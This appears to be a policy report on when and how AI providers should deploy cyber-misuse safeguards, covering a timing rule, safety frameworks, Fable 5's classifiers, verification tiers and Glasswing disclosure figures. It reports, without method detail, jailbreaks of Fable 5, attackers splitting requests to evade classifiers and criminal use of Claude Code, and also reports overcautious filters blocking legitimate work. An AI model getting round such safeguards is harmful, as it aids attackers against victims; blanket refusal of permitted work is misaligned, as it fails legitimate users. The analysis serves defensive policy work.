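Suppose a model receives a million legitimate security requests and 100 malicious ones each month, and a malicious request does 10,000 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. The value ratio is then 1. If blocking a request prevents all of its harm or good, a classifier that blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 10% of the legitimate ones has a targetedness ratio of 9. The product of the two ratios is 9, so the classifier is worthwhile even though it blocks 100,000 legitimate requests to stop 90 malicious ones. If half the harm happens anyway because attackers switch to another model, the product falls to 4.5.

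Anderljung and Hazell consider restrictions on capabilities a blunt tool because the developer often can't see the context of a request. They still think restrictions are warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is large and the restriction can be well targeted. For hacking, good targeting is the hardest of these conditions to meet, and it is the one better identity checks would help with most.

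### Is it worse to be late than early?

The events of June 2026 give Premise 5 some support. The government acted suddenly, Anthropic had no nationality check, and people entitled to use the models lost access for almost three weeks. Emergency measures are often broader than ones a provider has had time to prepare. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect governments that lack prepared options to overreact in the same way to future models. If a provider is late in adding safeguards to an open-weight model, it can't make up for the delay.

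Early restrictions also have drawbacks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these restrictions burden people who have done nothing wrong, before anyone has shown that the expected harm will occur. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it. It later lifted most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Designers of an early safeguard also have to guess how attackers will behave, so they may block the wrong things.

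Premise 5 is therefore not true of every safeguard. Whether it is true depends on how much harm the safeguard prevents and how much it gets in the way.

### A rule for timing

A simple calculation based on these losses gives a date for deploying the safeguard. Let c be the loss from each month the safeguard is in place before commodity misuse has begun. Let h be the loss from each month the safeguard is missing after misuse has begun, counting only harm it would have prevented. Let p be the probability that misuse has begun by a given date.

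Consider a provider that could deploy now or wait slightly longer. If misuse hasn't begun, waiting saves c per month. If it has, waiting costs h per month. On average, waiting is worthwhile as long as:

(1 − p)c > ph

The probability p rises over time until the two sides are equal:

p = c / (c + h)

The provider should deploy safeguards when p reaches this value. Retailers use the same reasoning to decide how much stock to order when unsold goods and missed sales have different costs. The rule assumes that the provider can't see misuse begin, which is realistic because the first cases are often discovered months later.

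Suppose that a forecaster thinks misuse is equally likely to begin before or after six months from now, and sees a 10% chance that it will begin within three. A lognormal distribution, which rules out negative delays but allows for long ones, can match both figures. Its deployment date in months is:

t = 6e^(0.54z)

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability c/(c + h), and 0.54 comes from ln 2 / 1.28. The last column of the table is based on an assumed build time of two months for the safeguard.

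| Cost of a late month | Deploy when p reaches | Deployment date | Start building |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = c | 50% | 6 months | After 4 months |
| h = 4.5c | 18% | 3.7 months | After 1.7 months |
| h = 9c | 10% | 3 months | After 1 month |
| h = 99c | 1% | 1.7 months | 0.3 months ago |

If deploying late is as harmful as deploying early, the provider should wait until there is a 50% chance that misuse has begun. If deploying late is nine times as harmful, as it is for the classifier in the earlier example, the safeguard should be ready at three months. If the safeguard stops only half as much harm, h falls to 4.5c and the safeguard should be ready later, at about 3.7 months. A weaker safeguard should therefore come later, because it burdens legitimate users just as much but provides less protection.

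The last row might describe logging, which hardly interferes with most people's work. At that ratio, the provider should already have started building. It should also have started at h = 9c if building takes four months instead of two. When a closed model goes on public sale and misuse may begin within weeks, the provider has to start building safeguards before the release.

### What the rule leaves out

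The rule includes the cost to legitimate users only until misuse begins, but the safeguard will keep blocking some of their requests afterwards. If that cost continues unchanged, waiting always saves c, and the threshold becomes c/h. In the example, this moves the 3-month date to 3.1 months and the 3.7-month date to about 4 months. The change matters more when c and h are equal, because the safeguard then never does more good than harm.

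The rule also treats a safeguard as either on or off, but a provider can start with logging, then block the most dangerous requests, and later block more. Each step has its own c and h, and so its own deployment date.

Harm is also unlikely to start at its full level. The first criminal to misuse a model may do little damage, and h may grow over many months as others follow, which is a reason to deploy the safeguard somewhat later. But h falls again when attackers can switch to an equally good open-weight model. If that is only a few weeks away, a safeguard with a high c may not be worth deploying.

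Users and the provider bear c, while most of h falls on victims who may never have used the model. A provider that bears all of c but only a tenth of h would act as if h were 0.9c when it is actually 9c, and would wait about 6.2 months instead of three. This is one reason governments might not want to leave the timing to companies.

Finally, forecast errors may be correlated. If AI progresses faster than expected, misuse may begin sooner and do more harm each month. If early misuse were twice as harmful, with h = 18c, the 3-month date would move earlier, to 2.5 months. The safeguards could also take longer to build, because the provider would have planned them for a weaker model. Providers that all rely on the same estimate of the open-weight gap could be late at once, leaving attackers several unprotected models to choose from.

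## What should trigger a safeguard, and what providers have done

A provider can rarely see the moment when misuse begins, so it has to tie its safeguards to something it can observe. Three triggers are available:

1. **Capability:** a model passes a test of hacking ability.
2. **Misuse:** somebody catches an attacker using a model.
3. **Date:** the day arrives by which a forecaster expects criminals to have the ability.

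### One attack and three triggers

In July 2025 a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations. Suppose that Anthropic had been deciding beforehand when to block requests for help with moving through a victim's network. Each trigger could have led it to act too early or too late:

| Trigger | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model passes a set of beginners' exercises, long before it can help with a real attack | A model completes a whole simulated network attack, which first happened with Mythos Preview, nine months after the thefts |
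| Misuse | A beginner shows off a simple ChatGPT script on a criminal forum in December 2022 | Anthropic discovers the thefts, after at least 17 organisations have lost data |
| Date | A forecaster picks January 2025 | A forecaster picks January 2026 |

The late capability test fails because it measures what a model can do alone. The extortionist could step in whenever Claude got stuck, so it was useful to him long before it could finish an attack alone. An easier test would have triggered safeguards earlier, but defenders would have lost the model's help for longer.

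Misuse is the only trigger that proves attackers want the ability, but usually someone has to be attacked first, and the provider has to notice the misuse.

Providers can deploy a safeguard on a set date without having a good test or waiting for someone to be attacked, but the date is only as good as the forecast behind it. AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to ten months through most of 2025. A provider that relied on this figure would have expected an open-weight model to match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, before that period began.

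A provider can also act on whichever trigger comes first. This lowers the risk of acting too late but raises the risk of acting too early, so it is better suited to low-burden safeguards such as logging than to broad blocking.

### The companies' safety frameworks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a framework for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. They revise them often, so the criteria may differ between versions.

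The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its safeguard requirements on a model's capability. A model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a complete operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it releases the model. At the next level, "Critical", it also needs them during development. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, though it had no definite evidence that it had. This approach reduces the risk of adding safeguards too late, but means adding some before they are needed.

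The same framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The release of a capable open-weight model could therefore give OpenAI a reason to relax a safeguard.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets a capability threshold for help with cyberattacks. The company runs "early warning" tests with a lower alert level, so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert level in 2025, and Google sped up its work on safeguards based on both that result and a forecast that a later version might reach the threshold within months.

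The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for hacking and listed cyber operations as an ability that needed further investigation. However, Anthropic based its decision to restrict Mythos Preview on the model's measured hacking ability.

None of the three companies makes observed misuse the main condition for adding safeguards, although all of them monitor for it.

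### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

The main steps in 2026 were:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview only to selected partners |
| Mid-April | Anthropic releases the weaker Opus 4.7 with new automatic blocking and opens a verification programme |
| 30 April | OpenAI limits GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
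| 12 June to 1 July | Fable 5 is unavailable because of US export controls |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens Mythos-class models to more verified defenders |

Anthropic said it restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers in April because the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing (Quartz, 2026). The project began with roughly 50 partners, and Anthropic later announced about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic's classifiers monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block anything, according to *Project Glasswing*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model.

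Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested its new safeguards on a less capable model, Opus 4.7, which it called the first model in this plan. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Launches Opus 4.7 AI Model* (2026) reports that the company also experimented with reducing the model's hacking ability during training, and that it meant to use what it learned in a wider release of Mythos-class models.

The trial lasted about eight weeks. A trial on a weaker model is a good way to measure how often a classifier blocks innocent users, but probably a worse way to test whether attackers can get past it, because they have less to gain from trying. Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch.

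### How Fable 5 blocks requests

Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from security software, industrial sabotage | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, lateral movement, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can identify trustworthy users better |
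| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately added the precaution in the third row, which it calls a "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who finds a small gap in the classifier should then get past it only with requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic says this happened in the Amazon case. Its account is plausible because weaker models could find the same flaws, but the company was defending its own product.

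When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 usually passes it to a weaker Opus model. Mistaken flags therefore do less harm, because legitimate users still get an answer. Anthropic says users should be able to see the switch. Visibility matters to users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had secretly imposed a separate restriction, which limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, and reversed it within about a day of the launch after a backlash.

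Some of Anthropic's blocking is meant to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. As those models improve, the rule should block less, without anyone having to choose an end date. GLM-5.3's release should have moved some flaws out of the blocked category, though Anthropic has not said how it updates the comparison.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) works similarly. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4j flaw would have been severe in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

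### Access for verified defenders

The second row of the table includes the everyday work of professional testers, so Anthropic needed a way to recognise them. Its verification programme opened in mid-April 2026 with a single level of access, which Anthropic replaced with three levels on 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the change and acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work".

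The lowest level, Defense Access, covers tasks such as incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development but is only for organisations. Specialized Access is for a few teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank payments. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* still prohibits approved users at every level from using the models for purposes such as extortion or the mass destruction of data.

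The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from a hacking benchmark:

| Access | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 |
| Red Team Access | 0 |

With Red Team Access, which is for approved testers, the model completed 34 of the tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. So the blocking worked on direct requests without reducing the number of tasks approved testers could complete. The results don't show how well the safeguards would work against someone who kept rewording a request or split it into harmless-looking parts, as the operators of GTG-1002 did.

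Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but says that high demand is making Red Team reviews take longer. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These rules should keep out many impostors, but they will also exclude new firms with honest, capable staff.

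Verification also makes approved accounts worth stealing, and criminals already trade in stolen keys to AI services. Anthropic therefore requires multi-factor authentication, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys, even for Defense Access. Applicants for the higher levels must also attest that they run background checks and use devices the organisation controls.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. AppSec Santa (2026) reported that OpenAI, which already had a Trusted Access for Cyber programme, had limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, about two weeks after Anthropic's programme opened. Z.ai, by contrast, gave its security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 and then published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls this arrangement temporary guardrails, and it is the clearest example of a safeguard with a fixed end date.

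Before October, Anthropic's verification programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so a testing firm outside Project Glasswing could not use it to get a Mythos-class model. By the time such firms could apply, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than a month. GLM-5.3 did not match the best closed models in every respect, but during that time attackers faced fewer obstacles to getting a strong hacking model than many professional defenders did.

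### Whether defenders used the time

Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger.

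Nobody outside the project can tell how many of the partners' flaws have been fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may patch their own products without saying where the finding came from. Outsiders can track only the open-source flaws, which Anthropic lists in a public ledger and which make up about 4% of the verified total.

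VulnCheck and Anthropic count the ledger's fixes differently. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, the people who look after the software. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 fixes among 5,087 reported flaws on its own dashboard. Anthropic includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied, while VulnCheck includes only entries with the status "fixed".

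Maintainers had fixed either 4% or 12% of the reported flaws by 2 November, depending on the count. VulnCheck also divides the 217 fixes it counted by all 37,966 of the models' findings, which gives 0.6%. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, because nobody had told them about most of those findings, and many may not be real flaws.

Anthropic's own figures show that reports grew much faster than fixes. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the numbers for May:

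| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported flaws | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Not yet fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week over this period. At that rate, fixing the rest would take almost four years. But maintainers had had less than two months to deal with many of the reports, because the public ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between 8 September and 2 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The share with fixes may therefore rise.

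Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's questions about VulnCheck's criticism when the article appeared. It had already conceded part of the point in October, when it announced further help for defenders and wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). On its dashboard, Anthropic describes human review of the findings as the slowest step.

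Maintainers now do some of that review. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to them without a check by an outside security firm, in some cases because they had asked for everything. Anthropic says 94.2% of reviewed findings were genuine, but the firms had reviewed only 17% of all findings. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer may decide not to fix.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 unreviewed reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. Curl's maintainers have received so many reports from all sources that since 26 October they have handled those of low and medium severity in public.

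VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 registered flaws it could trace to Anthropic, or 0.45%, about a third of the usual share. Maintainers may have fixed the dangerous flaws in time, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers. VulnCheck favours the second explanation, but its count is consistent with both. VulnCheck also sells data about software flaws, which may have affected its tone.

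The time was therefore useful for finding flaws, but open-source maintainers fixed relatively few of them before GLM-5.3 was released. On 8 September, shortly after the release, VulnCheck found 202 flaws marked as fixed. The large companies in Project Glasswing may have done much better, since they control their own products and have staff to write patches.

Defenders will have less time to fix flaws before they become public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. For other flaws, the wait is 45 days. Anthropic says that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days. It will allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical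 infrastructure.

The ledger offers some support for this reasoning. In November, 23% of its entries were duplicates, while 12.7% of the flaws in Herr and colleagues' 2017 study had more than one finder. The figures are not strictly comparable, because some of the duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice. A shorter deadline may also do harm if a maintainer already has more reports than they can handle.

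### Effects on attackers and defenders

There is little evidence that safeguards stop real attackers. The benchmark shows that safeguards block direct requests, and Anthropic's researchers found that simple tricks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against protected Claude models. But nobody has published a comparison of how much harm similar attackers did with and without strict safeguards.

Account bans often come after some harm. Anthropic stopped both the extortionist and GTG-1002 only after they had broken into systems. But most of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude to prepare attacks, not run them, so some of those earlier bans probably prevented harm.

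Banned attackers can switch to open-weight models. The attacker who broke into about 100 companies in October 2026 ran DeepSeek models inside Claude Code, which suggests an attacker can use a closed developer's scaffold without its model. Safeguards may have pushed the attacker towards open weights, but DeepSeek was also far cheaper, and the attacker may never have tried a Claude model. There seems to be no study of whether banned attackers switch models, open new accounts or give up.

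Switching may still leave an attacker with a less capable model. Axios reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was worse than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at developing exploits but better than both at finding known flaws. An attacker who needed new exploits would therefore have lost some ability by switching, while one who mainly needed to find known flaws might have lost very little.

There is more direct evidence that safeguards hinder legitimate users. Hugging Face's staff met refusals while investigating a break-in at the company. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa had a request blocked one spring morning and gained approval through Anthropic's programme that afternoon. A half-day delay is minor for research but would matter during an attack.

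Filters for other subjects have made similar mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model. Fable 5 soon answered the question normally. Anthropic says it started with a very broad biology filter while it worked on a more precise one, because waiting would have delayed the release for everyone.

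### Before release or after it

Criminals have begun misusing public models within three weeks to two months of release. A provider therefore needs to have a safeguard ready at launch if it would take longer than that to build, or if it can't make up for the safeguard's absence later:

| Safeguard | When it is needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and monitoring | Before release | The provider can't investigate activity that it never recorded |
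| Blocking of the most dangerous requests | Before release | Misuse can begin within weeks |
| Early access for defenders | Before release | Its value lies in reaching defenders before attackers |
| Identity checks | Before release if broad blocking would otherwise stop defenders | Anthropic needed four months after Fable 5's launch to offer Red Team Access |
| More precise classifiers | Can follow | Real use shows which harmless requests the first version blocks |
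| Fixes for particular jailbreaks | Can follow | Anthropic built one in under three weeks |
| Account bans | Can follow | The provider needs evidence about the user first |

The safeguards in the last three rows can follow only if the earlier ones already work. Most of this evidence comes from one company, and another provider's costs and build times may differ.

A provider without identity checks can release a model with broad blocking, as Anthropic did, or delay the release. Releasing it gives most users the benefits sooner but leaves many security professionals without its help. The harm depends on what else they can use, and is greater if attackers already have a comparable open-weight model, because defenders then lack help that attackers have.

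For an open-weight model, any testing, removal of hacking skills or early access for defenders has to come before publication. Z.ai gave its partners two weeks of early access to look for flaws, which is less than the 30 days that even Anthropic's shortened policy allows maintainers to fix a serious one.
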